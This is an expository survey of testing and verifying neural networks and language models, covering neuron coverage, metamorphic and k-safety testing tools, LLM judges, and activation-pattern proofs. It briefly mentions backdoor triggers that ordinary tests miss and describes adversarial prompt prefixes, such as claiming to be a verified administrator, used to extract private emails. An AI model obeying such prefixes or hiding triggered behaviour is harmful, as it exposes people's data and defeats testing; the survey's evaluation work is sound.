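Neuron coverage adapts code coverage to neural networks. It is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates, meaning that it raises the neuron's output above some threshold. According to *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023), Pei and colleagues proposed it as the first coverage measure based on a network's internals. The hope is that inputs that activate the same neurons follow the same internal logic, much as inputs to a program can follow the same path.

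A network with two neurons can show the problem. The first neuron outputs *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −*x* if *x* is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, so it computes the absolute value of *x*. Together, the inputs 1 and −1 activate both neurons, which gives 100% neuron coverage. The property "the output never exceeds 10" holds for both inputs, but it fails for 12, which activates the same neuron as 1.

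Full coverage is also easy to reach in real networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100% neuron coverage, so high coverage doesn't show that a network was tested carefully. The paper also reports that further tests still found unusual behaviour after coverage was complete.

Researchers have proposed many finer measures. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into intervals and count how many intervals the tests reach, and others are based on combinations of neurons. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven such measures on six combinations of model and dataset, with test sets of five sizes. It concludes from these 210 configurations that coverage is not a good indicator of how many faults a test set finds. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection*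 found that using coverage to decide which tests to run first was neither effective nor efficient.

According to *NPC* (2022), a more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how these measures relate to the network's decisions. A test that activates one more neuron may or may not make the network do anything new, but when a test executes a new line of a program, a programmer can read the line and see what case it handles. Full code coverage doesn't guarantee uniformity either, as the faulty quicksort showed, but measuring coverage does show programmers which code no test has reached, so they can inspect it.

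*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) examines NLC, a proposed coverage criterion whose designers had argued that it alone met all eight of their requirements. The paper concludes that NLC isn't a coverage criterion, because its values have no upper limit. Another measure, which scores how surprising an input is compared with the training data, had the same defect until its designers added bounds and divided the range into intervals. Tests could then cover the intervals, but the designers chose them, and they need not match any division that the network makes.

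One way of grouping inputs by neurons does have a firm mathematical basis. If every neuron in a network either passes on its total or outputs 0, as in the example with two neurons, then all inputs that switch on exactly the same neurons form a group within which the network's output is a linear function of its input. One passing test still isn't enough, as 1 and 12 show, but a standard algorithm can prove or refute a linear property for the whole group. However, 300 neurons can be switched on in up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a large network has far too many groups to check one by one.

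### Hidden faults and smooth networks

A defender of network testing could fairly object that ordinary programs also contain isolated faults. The function that fails only at 7919 is an invented example, and Bernot and colleagues give a nastier one. Their program stores a stack, and its function "top" should return the element added last. The program keeps a hidden count of the elements added since the last removal. If the count is exactly one, "top" returns the height of the stack instead.

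The usual way to check whether two stacks are equal is to compare their heights and top elements, remove the top elements and compare again. Bernot and colleagues give two stacks that pass this check although the program treats them differently, because each removal resets the count to zero. Testers who see only inputs and outputs could miss the fault for a long time. But the source code contains the line "if the count is 1, return the height", and they say that any test based on the code would find the fault.

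Gaudel and Le Gall point out that every testing method assumes something about the system, because an erratic or "diabolic" one could pass a set of tests and fail later. Someone can train a network to misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger, and ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it. A dishonest programmer can do the same with a program, but has to leave the trigger somewhere in the code, where another programmer may find it.

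They also list more basic assumptions, including that a program is deterministic and that its results don't depend on hidden internal state. Even testing every possible input proves nothing for certain if the program might give a different result next time. For ordinary programs, a tool can check some of these assumptions by analysing the source code. A language model that samples its replies at random is not deterministic, so testing all 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts once each would not show that it never gives a bad reply.

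Networks also have an advantage over programs, which is that their outputs often vary smoothly. A program can return entirely different results for 7918 and 7919. A network that works on continuous inputs such as brightness values usually can't jump like that. Suppose the score for the right answer leads by a margin *m*, and a change of length *r* can alter this lead by at most *Lr*. The answer then can't change within a distance of

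m / L

With m = 5 and L = 10, one test covers every input within a distance of 0.5. This again proves uniformity, and it doesn't require knowing what the neurons mean.

A useful value for *L* is hard to find. The simplest method multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change. If each of 20 layers can at most double a change, *L* is about a million, and the guaranteed distance shrinks to 0.000005. Better methods give tighter limits, but Chen and colleagues note that exact worst-case verification is still hard to scale to modern networks.

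Random sampling can also miss failures in a smooth network. If such a network is clearly wrong at one point, it must also be wrong in a small ball around that point, so a random draw has some chance of hitting the failure. But in 3,072 dimensions, halving a ball's radius leaves only about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of its volume, so a failure region can be quite wide and random tests will still almost never hit it.

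In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso instead conclude from such failures that properties of networks should be statements about probability, since it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only on very unlikely inputs. They consider it very unlikely that a trained network would behave correctly on its entire input space, because training is a random process.

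Mangal and colleagues' proposal is sensible for a network that sorts parcels, since senders don't choose parcels to make it fail. It is much less reassuring for a model that people try to trick, because a prompt's probability under last month's traffic is a poor guide to how often it will occur once someone has found that it works and posted it online. The proposal also replaces the universal claim with a distributional one, for which random sampling already provides the evidence.

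Testing whether a model treats all members of a group alike takes as many prompts as testing the property on the group directly, and it still leaves room for rare exceptions, so it cannot establish the universal claim. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 pairs of prompts from a group and the model treats both members of every pair alike. The probability that a random pair disagrees is then below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If a share ε of the group fails, two random members disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so for a model that mostly passes, ε is below about 0.05%. The tester has run 6,000 prompts to get this limit, and 6,000 ordinary tests without a failure give the same one.

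Support for a uniformity hypothesis therefore has to come from something other than more test runs. For the comparison function, it comes from reading three lines of code. For a smoothed detector, it comes from a theorem that covers changes to a few tokens. Nobody has anything comparable for "all the ways to ask for this", which is the group of inputs that claims about language models usually have to cover. This difference from programs remains despite the objections. Faults in programs can be just as hard to find, but a tester can usually inspect the reason for treating a group of inputs alike and split the group if the reason is wrong.

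Gaudel's rule is never to present a test set without the assumptions behind it. A developer who followed this rule when reporting that a model had refused 1,000 harmful requests would also state an assumption such as "the model treats every rewording of these requests, in conversations of any length, as it treated the originals". Readers would then know which assumption to challenge.

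## Property-based tests of neural networks

A tester can state exactly what a correctly sorted list looks like, but nobody can write down the correct output for every photograph or prompt, so someone would have to label each test case by hand. A prompt can also have many acceptable replies, and Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that human labellers may disagree about which are correct.

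Testers often know how two outputs should be related even if they don't know what either should be. A bank may not know whether an applicant deserves a loan, but if its model approves the application, the model should also approve the same application with a higher income. This is a metamorphic relation, like the rule that sin(π − x) equals sin(x). Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed testing programs this way in 1998, according to Terragni.

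Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation for k inputs as a rule of the form

A(x₁, …, xₖ) ⇒ B(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ))

In the loan example, k is 2. *A* requires the two applications to be identical except that the second has a higher income, and *B* rules out approving the first and refusing the second. A k-safety property is a rule for which k runs of the model are enough to show a violation, so the loan rule is a 2-safety property. "Refuse anyone with no income" is a 1-safety property, since approving one such applicant violates it.

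If *x* stands for a pair of applications, the loan rule has the form "*P(x)* implies *Q(f(x))*", so the zero-failure bound applies to independently drawn pairs. But the rule is much weaker than correctness, because a model that refuses every applicant never violates it.

### From a written rule to thousands of tests

The loan example comes from Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*. Their tool, Nomos, turns such rules into tests. In its notation, the loan rule could look like this:

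```
input x1;
var v1 := getFeat(x1, 1);            # income
var v2 := v1 + randInt(1000, 10000);
var x2 := setFeat(x1, 1, v2);
requires v2 <= 200000;
output d1;
output d2;
{
  d1 = predict(x1)
  d2 = predict(x2)
}
ensures d1 <= d2;                    # 0 = refuse, 1 = approve
```

The specification takes an application, x1, and builds a copy, x2, with a higher income. The "requires" line is the precondition, here a limit that keeps the income plausible. The "ensures" line is the condition on the outputs, and it fails only if the model approves x1 and refuses x2.

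Nomos translates the specification into a test harness, a Python program that runs the tests. The harness picks a random application from a source such as the dataset's test examples and raises the income by a random amount. If the new income exceeds the limit, it discards the pair and tries again. Otherwise, it runs the model on both applications, compares the decisions and records any violation. It continues until it has run the chosen number of valid tests.

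Christakis and colleagues wrote 32 properties for models they had trained on seven tasks. The models predicted reoffending and credit risk, recognised handwritten digits and spoken commands, judged the sentiment of hotel reviews, and controlled a simulated moon lander and a walking robot. Each test harness ran 5,000 tests with each of ten random seeds. Of the 32 properties, 26 were violated by at least one model. For example, a promotion at work should not make someone less likely to get credit, but the credit network violated this rule about 48 times per run.

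All the experiments took about a day and a half on one machine. For most networks, 5,000 tests took 5 to 20 minutes. The tests for the walking robot took up to 13 hours because its network makes many decisions in a single test.

The moon lander's engines behave partly at random, so one landing proves little. The harness runs ten games from a normal start and ten from an easier one, with the ground further away. Both sets use the same ten random seeds, so that chance can't make the easier games harder. The property is that the lander wins at least as many of the easier games as of the normal ones. This is a 20-safety property because it compares the results of 20 games.

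Six properties held in every test. For four of them, the researchers noticed that the features in question almost never affected the models' decisions, so the models satisfied those properties almost trivially.

Some false properties also passed testing. One rule for the reoffending network was that more prior offences should not lower the predicted risk. The ten runs averaged 0.5 violations, or five in total, so at least five runs passed all 5,000 tests even though the property is false. This is consistent with the zero-failure bound, because 5,000 tests without a failure only limit the violation rate to about 0.06%.

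*Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) introduces LaZ, an extension that makes these tests faster by skipping model calls that can't change the result. If the bank's model refuses the first application, the loan rule holds whatever the model decides about the second, so LaZ skips the second call. For the moon lander, suppose the model has played 15 of its 20 games and won six from the normal start and two from the easier one. Only three games from the easier start remain, so its wins there can't exceed five. The test has already failed, and LaZ skips the last five games.

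Before each call, LaZ finds such cases by calculating the range of results still possible. It also tries different orders of calls on the first 10% of tests and keeps the fastest. On the same 32 properties, it found as many violations as Nomos and was faster on 31 of them, with a median gain of 33%. Running a third more tests in the same time would lower the upper limit after a clean run by a quarter.

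The approach also works for models that translate programs between programming languages. Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, tested several of them against 38 properties and found violations. One property was that renaming a function's parameter should not change how many parameters the translated function has.

### Searching a stand-in for violations

Nomos changes existing examples at random, so it can easily miss rare violations. Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCheck*, describe a tool that searches for them more deliberately:

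1. It runs the model on random inputs and records the predictions.
2. It trains a simple stand-in, either a decision tree or a small neural network, to imitate those predictions.
3. It translates the stand-in and the negated property into logical formulas, and a solver looks for inputs on which the stand-in violates the property.
4. It runs the real model on those inputs and keeps the ones that really are violations. It uses the others to retrain the stand-in, then repeats the search.

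Sharma and colleagues compared MLCheck with Hypothesis on 36 combinations of a classifier and a property. The classifiers assigned things to categories such as "person", "actor" and "place", and a typical property required the model to label every actor as a person too. Hypothesis found violations in 12 of the 36 cases and MLCheck in 17. In four of the five extra cases, at least one version of MLCheck found a violation in all 20 runs and Hypothesis in none. The 20 Hypothesis runs in each of those cases would therefore have supported a false claim about the classifier.

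Another comparison tested the property that the model assigns a particular label, such as 4, to every image containing a certain pattern of pixels. Hypothesis stopped with an error because it couldn't generate enough images that contained the pattern. The researchers suspect that 100 pixel values were too many for it. A generator that wrote the pattern into every image might well have avoided the problem.

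MLCheck found violations of this property in every run when the stand-in was a small network, but hardly any when it was a decision tree, probably because the tree imitated the image network badly. So the property may be false even if MLCheck finds no violation. Even a proof that the stand-in satisfies the property wouldn't cover the real model. Sharma and colleagues expect the solver to struggle with images that have thousands of input values. The tool also can't test statistical properties, which language models usually require.

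### Rules about text

Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks from earlier papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. One relation is that a paraphrase should not change the answer. Asked whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 answered "neutral" for the original text but "entailment" for a paraphrase. If the paraphrase kept the meaning, at least one answer must be wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which.

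The three models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average. They are old, so this figure is weak evidence about current models. The false alarms are more informative because they come mainly from the method. When the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes their tool, reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

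Some false alarms arose because the paraphrase changed the meaning, so the two inputs didn't meet the relation's condition. In others, the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. Terragni notes that the similarity score used to compare outputs effectively becomes part of the oracle. The tests also miss errors, because a model passes if it gives the same wrong answer to both versions. Tests with human-labelled answers found more faults overall, but the relations caught some that those tests missed.

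### Lumos and its intervals

Most of these tools produce a list of violations. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for tests that instead estimate how often a model behaves as desired. The tester describes possible scenarios as a graph, whose nodes might be questions, objects on a road or medical facts. The program picks part of the graph at random, with probabilities the tester sets, turns it into a prompt and sends the prompt to the model. A judge then decides whether the response satisfies the property. After many independent repetitions, the program calculates a confidence interval, usually Clopper-Pearson, for how often the property holds.

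One program tests whether a model stays safe throughout a conversation. It uses a graph whose nodes are harmful questions and whose edges connect questions with similar meanings. The program picks a question at random, then an unused neighbour, then another, and asks all three in one conversation. The conversation passes only if a judge rates all three replies safe. Each conversation counts as one trial, so neither the model nor the judge may carry anything over to the next.

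Chaudhary and colleagues also tested two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2-VL-7B and Llava-1.5-7B, on simulated driving scenes. They used 200 scenes for each combination of question and weather. These are the 95% intervals for the share of correct answers:

| Question | Correct answer | Model | Clear | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | always yes | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
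| | | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | yes if there is a barrier | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| | | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Does a building block the route? | always no | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |
| | | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |

The main finding is that Qwen2-VL gives "incorrect and unsafe" responses at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. This covers simulated scenes in which the car approaches a junction in heavy rain with nothing in its way. The program fixes these conditions, so the images can differ only in details that the simulator fills in. The question is always the same and the right answer is always "yes", so every failure is a wrong "no". In one example, the model advised against turning because of poor visibility. The model fails the test by being too cautious, so "unsafe" seems too strong a word.

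Llava's results on braking are more worrying. In clear weather it was right at most 30% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. In one scene with a barrier straight ahead, its answer was that the road was clear and the car didn't need to stop. Braking is also the better test because the right answer depends on the image, whereas a model that always output "yes" would get a perfect score on right turns.

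The other main finding is that Qwen-3 4B, a small language model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. The tests use the first ten prompts from a dataset based on emails from the energy company Enron. Each prompt asks the model to complete a person's email address. Before each prompt, the program adds an instruction to act as a data recovery tool, mixed with a random selection from 20 further instructions, such as a claim that the user is a verified administrator. It draws 50 of these prefixes per prompt.

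The privacy test uses the tool from *BEAVER* (2025) rather than judging sampled replies. The tool calculates limits on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt satisfies a property, and it requires access to the model's token probabilities. It explores possible replies token by token. Once the beginning of a reply reveals an address, every continuation counts as a leak, so the tool can add that beginning's whole probability to the total for leaks. Lumos then averages the limits over the 50 prefixes and adds a margin for sampling error.

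The 24% is an average over ten prompts. For three of them, the probability of a safe reply was at most 20.87%, which means a leak at least 79% of the time. For the other seven, the test did not establish any leak. With 50 prefixes, the margin for sampling error alone is 20.87 percentage points, so BEAVER's own upper bound on the probability of a safe reply must have been practically zero for every prefix on those three prompts.

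The average was 24% with or without the adversarial instructions, and the same three prompts leaked in both cases. For Llama-3.2 3B, however, the instructions raised the proven leak rate from zero to about 10%.

When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one reply per prompt, the interval for safe replies was 94% to 99% for both models. They explain that sampled replies reflect the models' default settings, whereas BEAVER considers all possible replies. This explanation isn't very convincing for Qwen. If three of the ten prompts almost always cause a leak, roughly 30% of sampled replies should contain one, and default settings usually favour replies that are already likely. Without a better explanation, it would be unwise to treat the 24% as the leak rate users would experience.

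### When the output is random

Many tests of language models sample a reply once and treat the result as fixed. Suppose a language model approves a borderline loan application 90% of the time, whatever the income. A test that runs the application once at each of two incomes will produce an approval followed by a refusal in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs, even though income has no effect. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the problem but may not remove it. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) explains that replies can still vary because of how the hardware runs calculations in parallel.

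*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that a relation may hold in a few runs and fail in later ones. It recommends running the same group of inputs repeatedly and reporting failure probabilities. Cho and colleagues found that random variation was not a major concern in their tests, but those tasks had short answers. For AI agents, tools and the environment add further variation, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) concludes that no comprehensive framework exists for handling it.

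If a model's outputs are random, the loan rule has to be about probabilities, for example "a higher income must not lower the chance of approval". Such a rule takes many more runs to test. If a higher income cut the approval rate from 90% to 85%, the tester would need nearly 700 replies to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

To test a rule that forbids an output altogether, such as "never reveal an email address", the tester has to state a tolerated rate and what it refers to. "At most 0.1% of replies to prompts from this generator reveal an address" is a claim about an average, and about 3,000 clean replies to independently drawn prompts support it. Even if that claim is true, a few prompts could nearly always cause a leak, like the three in the Enron test.

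A stricter claim is that for at least 99% of prompts, the chance of a leak is at most 0.1%. To support this by sampling, a tester would need about 3,000 clean replies to each of about 314 prompts, or more than 900,000 in all. A tool like BEAVER can replace the 3,000 replies per prompt with a calculation, if it can bound the chance of a leak tightly enough.

### When the judge is another model

A string search was enough to judge the driving answers, because the program had the right answer to each question. For open-ended replies, the oracle is often another model, which also makes mistakes. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the judge's accuracy.

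Let *p* be the true failure rate and let *s* be the share of failures that the judge catches. If the judge is equally likely to catch any failure, each test detects one with probability *ps*. The chance of no detections in *n* independent tests is (1 − ps)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives

p ≤ 3/(ns), approximately

The oracle in the earlier example misses half of all failures (s = 0.5), so for n = 3,000 the upper limit is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. The tester would have to run 6,000 tests to match the 0.1% limit that a perfect oracle gives with 3,000.

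This calculation requires a value for *s*, which is hard to measure. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) recommends checking model judges against human labels. Suppose people reread a random 300 of the 3,000 replies that the judge passed and find no failures. The rate of missed failures could still be as high as about 1%, ten times the limit that the tester hoped to claim.

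The tester could instead give the judge some known failures. If it catches 10 out of 20, the 95% interval for *s* runs from 27% to 73%. Using the lower value raises the limit on *p* from 0.2% to 0.37%. The guaranteed confidence also falls from 95% to 92.5%, because both estimates can be wrong. Even this could be too optimistic, since somebody has already recognised the known failures, and they may be easier to catch than the rest.

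False alarms cause a different problem. If the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of good replies, the share of replies it flags is

q = ps + (1 − p)f, so p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Suppose the judge flags 2% of replies and s = 0.5. If *f* is 1.5%, the true failure rate is about 1%, but if *f* is 1%, the rate is about 2%. A half-point error in *f* can therefore double the estimate, and running more tests doesn't correct the error. People can remove false alarms by reading every flagged reply, which is practical when few replies are flagged.

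### Who chooses the inputs

Generated inputs may also be unrealistic. If a test raises only the income on a loan application, it can produce an applicant with a very high salary in an unskilled job. MLCheck has a setting that keeps each value within the range found in the training data, but Sharma and colleagues switched it off in their experiments, so some of the violations they counted may involve impossible people. Even with the setting on, the tool could produce a 20-year-old who has worked for 30 years.

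A violation on an impossible application disproves the claim that the rule holds for every input the software accepts, but it matters little to a bank that will never receive such an application. To make a claim about how often the rule fails in practice, the tester has to decide which inputs are possible and how common each kind is.

In Lumos, the programmer makes that decision by setting the probabilities, and it can change the result substantially. Qwen2-VL answered the right-turn question correctly in about 83% of clear scenes and 6% of rainy ones. It would be right about 75% of the time if one scene in ten were rainy, and about 45% of the time if half were.

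The choice of prompts had a similar effect on the privacy result. With only the three prompts that leaked, the proven leak rate would have been 79% instead of 24%, and with only the other seven it would have been zero. Chaudhary and colleagues used the first ten prompts in the dataset rather than a random sample, so their interval doesn't apply to the rest of the dataset. But because a Lumos program contains the scenarios and the sampling procedure, anyone who disagrees with their choice of prompts can change it and run the test again.

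## Inferring rules from a network's activations

In all of these tests, somebody had to write the rule first. A detector can also propose rules for a network, but it has no named variables to watch, only the activations of neurons. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, used those activations to infer rules of the form

activation pattern ⇒ output property

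A rule inferred from a network's activations might be "if neuron 3 is on and neuron 12 is off, the network classifies the image as a 2", where "on" means the activation is positive. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the released version of a tool that infers such rules and is the closest counterpart of Daikon for neural networks.

### A rule small enough to prove by hand

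The 2019 paper explains the idea with a tiny network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer has two neurons, *a* and *b*, and its second layer has *c* and *d*:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂), b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b), d = max(0, −0.5a + 0.1b)

The score for class 1 is c − d, and the score for class 2 is d − c. For the input (1, −1), *a* is on and *b* is off, and the output is class 1. That run suggests the rule "if *a* is on and *b* is off, the output is class 1", and a little algebra proves it. If *b* is 0, then *c* equals 0.5a, which is positive, and *d* is 0. The rule holds for every input with this pattern, and these inputs make up a quarter of the plane.

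A rule about the second layer covers more inputs. Whenever *c* is on and *d* is off, the network chooses class 1, and this condition holds on about 44% of the plane. But those are all the inputs that the network puts in class 1, so the rule does little more than restate how the network chooses between the scores. Gopinath and colleagues warn that rules from a layer too close to the output may be uninteresting for this reason. By contrast, rules that fix every neuron up to some early layer may apply only to one input and a few near copies.

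### Rules for handwritten digits

For larger networks, Prophecy learns the patterns from data:

1. It runs the network on many inputs and records the activations at one layer, along with whether each output has the desired property.
2. It fits a decision tree that predicts the property from the activations. Each branch of the tree compares one neuron with a threshold.
3. It finds the pure leaves, where all the training inputs have the same label, and turns the path to each one into a rule.
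4. It checks the rules on held-out data and can then try to prove them with Marabou, a solver for neural networks.

Daikon starts from templates and Prophecy starts from a decision tree, but both report rules that had no exceptions in the observed runs. Gopinath and colleagues give three examples of Prophecy's rules for a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. A rule's precision is the share of matching images for which its prediction is right. Precision on the training images is always 100%, because Prophecy keeps only pure leaves.

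| What the rule predicts | Matching training images | Precision on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| the network correctly outputs 2 | 917 | 94.66% |
| the network correctly outputs 5 | 4,332 | 100% |
| the network misclassifies the image | 54 | 80% |

The rule about misclassification fails to generalise. It was right for all 54 matching training images but for only 80% of the matching held-out images. That figure is rough, since it may come from as few as 15 images, but even one exception disproves the rule.

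If this rule had been fixed in advance and then held on 54 independent images, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 5.4%. That limit doesn't apply here because the tree searched a huge number of patterns for ones that fit these images. The network was also trained on these images, so its behaviour on them isn't typical.

The finite-hypothesis bound accounts for the search, but it is too loose to be useful for such a rare pattern. The rule sets seven thresholds on a layer of 32 neurons, and with 60,000 training images there are roughly 10⁴⁶ such rules. Even ignoring the network's own training, the bound would only limit the rule's failures to about 0.18% of all images. Only 0.09% of the training images match the pattern, so a rule that was wrong every time the pattern matched could still satisfy the bound.

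### What the solver proves

Prophecy tries to prove the rule with the most matching training images for a given label. It first finds the lowest and highest values of each pixel and each neuron in the layer across those images. For each of the other nine digits, it then uses Marabou to check whether any input within these limits gets a higher score for that digit. If Marabou shows that no such input exists for any of the nine, the network outputs the same digit for every input within the limits.

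Marabou proved the rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule concerns the network's last layer, whose ten neurons are presumably the scores for the ten digits. It requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and every other neuron except neuron 9 to be at most 1,778.3. If these are the scores, the rule already guarantees that 5 scores higher than every digit except 9, so Marabou only had to prove that it also scores higher than 9.

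The rule for 2 uses an earlier layer and was much harder to verify. In 20 minutes, Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3.

When a proof fails or takes too long, Prophecy shrinks the region. It first fixes the layer's activations to those of a single training image, and if that isn't enough, it fixes the pixels too. The last step always succeeds, because the region is now one image whose output the tool has already recorded. This guarantees that the procedure ends, but a successful proof may cover only that one image, so it is informative only together with the region it covers.

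Even a proof for the whole box covers less than the rule, because the box's edges depend on the sample, just as Daikon's numeric ranges do. A 5 that extends slightly further into a corner than any of the 4,332 training images might match the pattern and still be outside the box. Within the box, the proof still covers an enormous number of untried images, including any adversarial ones.

The proof also concerns only the network's output, not whether that output is correct. Prophecy inferred the rule from images that the network classified correctly, but Marabou cannot determine which digit an untried image shows. Gopinath and colleagues had the same difficulty with a network that predicts the noise of an aircraft wing section. They wanted predictions within 0.192 of the true value, but the true values for untried inputs are unknown. They therefore required only that predictions stay within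 the range of the matching training outputs, widened by 0.192.

Inferred rules may be more useful as intermediate steps in a proof. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that condition *A* on the inputs of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system, guarantees advice *B*. If Prophecy finds a pattern σ in a middle layer that implies *B*, the engineer can prove "A ⇒ σ" on the first part of the network and "σ ⇒ B" on the rest. Gopinath and colleagues found that such proofs take less computation when split this way. Together, the two parts prove that the network gives advice *B* in every flight situation that satisfies *A*, and a person can describe those situations without running the network. The proof is valid even though σ was inferred from a sample.

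### Rules for a vision-language model

The 2025 paper also tries Prophecy on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP correctly identified 98.12% of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks. The researchers took all 97 errors and 400 of the correct cases, recorded 263,168 activations per picture, and looked for rules that predict whether CLIP is right.

Both of the main rules had 100% precision on the training pictures. On held-out pictures, the rule for correct answers had a precision of 66.99% and the rule for errors 36.36%. These figures and the published recall rates imply the following counts:

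| Rule | Correctly classified held-out pictures that match | Misclassified held-out pictures that match |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP is right | 69 of 100 | 34 of 49 |
| CLIP is wrong | 7 of 100 | 4 of 49 |

The rule for correct answers matched 69% of the pictures that CLIP got right and 69% of those it got wrong, so it could not distinguish between them. The rule for errors was hardly better. Gopinath and colleagues write that the rules "show potential in capturing the logic" behind the model's behaviour, but these results don't support that. With 263,168 activations and only 348 training pictures, a tree can easily find thresholds that separate the two groups by chance. Gopinath and colleagues report no attempt to prove either rule.

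### Patterns that cover most of a digit

Choosing the pattern differently leads to much more general proofs. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) run a digit-recognition network on all training images of one digit and look for neurons that are nearly always on or nearly always off. Those neurons form the pattern, and the others may be in either state. Their main network has 1,024 neurons in four layers.

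If the pattern includes only neurons that were in the same state for every training image of a 1, then 1,124 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 follow it (99%). But Marabou found inputs that follow this pattern and get another label. Adding neurons that were in the same state for at least 99% of those training images makes the pattern stricter, and only 959 of the test images follow it (84%). Marabou proved that the network outputs 1 for every input that follows this stricter pattern, without restricting the inputs to a box around the training images.

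By comparison, proofs about small changes to known images covered none of the test images. Two people's handwritten 1s usually differ by far more than such proofs allow, even though they activate many of the same neurons. In the terms used earlier, the pattern defines a group of inputs with proven uniformity.

However, the group is defined by what happens inside the network. To find out whether a new image belongs to it, a tester has to run the network, and by then the output is known. The proof alone can't support the claim "the network recognises handwritten 1s", because it doesn't show which handwritten 1s follow the pattern. Of the 1,135 test images of 1s, 959 followed it, which gives a 95% interval of about 82% to 87% for new images from the same source. Images from another source could follow the pattern far less often. The universal claim about the pattern is therefore useful only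 with a distributional claim about how many inputs follow it.

As with Prophecy, the proof doesn't guarantee that the output is right. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that follows a proved pattern for 1, and note that such images can be ambiguous to people too.

The pattern also works as a monitor. An image that doesn't follow it may still be a 1, but the proof doesn't apply, so the system could refer the image to a person.

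In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), Geng, Wang and colleagues made the patterns more general by removing neurons one at a time, keeping each removal only if Marabou could still prove the rule. For the digit 1, this cut the pattern from 745 neurons to 491 and raised its coverage of test images from 70% to 98.6%. (The original pattern covered fewer images here than in the earlier paper.) For the digits 0 and 4, coverage rose to 98.8% and 97.5%.

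The looser pattern from 2022 had almost the same coverage but had counterexamples. It was based only on what the training images had in common, whereas the solver checked every step of the new pattern.

Results were more modest on ACAS Xu, a safety system. For one type of encounter, boxes around three known inputs covered about 4% of the region where the right advice is "weak left". A pattern learned from the whole region and then reduced in the same way covered 32%, leaving about two thirds of the region without a guarantee.

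### How far solvers scale

For a network of 1,024 neurons, removing the neurons from the pattern for 0 took 751 calls to Marabou, each limited to five minutes. Solvers avoid checking most on/off patterns individually, but according to *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), the computation needed for verification in the worst case still grows exponentially, as the number of patterns does.

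Activation patterns are hard to verify even in small image networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with 2,568 neurons, Geng and colleagues could verify patterns only by also limiting how far each pixel could change from a known image. At the widest limit they tried, verification succeeded for three of seven images, and only with their strictest patterns.

Geng and colleagues examined the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers of the image classifier VGG-19. They called verification "currently impossible" and estimated patterns without proving them. These patterns rejected all the adversarial images that the researchers generated, but an attacker who knew a pattern could search for adversarial images that follow it, and without a proof nobody can rule out that such images exist.

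### Proofs built on an explanation

An explanation of how a network works may reduce the number of patterns a prover has to search. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this on very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each model receives *K* numbers and should output the largest.

Suppose a model is meant to output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Running it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, would establish its exact accuracy. Now suppose a researcher has worked out that the model gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. The researcher could check how much more weight the model gives to the larger of two numbers, across only 4,096 ordered pairs, and how reliably it copies each number. These results could then be used to prove a lower limit on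 accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure, in which a program called a verifier takes the model's weights and the explanation and returns a limit that is guaranteed to hold even in the worst case. The verifier checks the explanation against the weights, so a wrong explanation can weaken the limit but can't make it false. The strength of the limit therefore also measures how good the explanation is.

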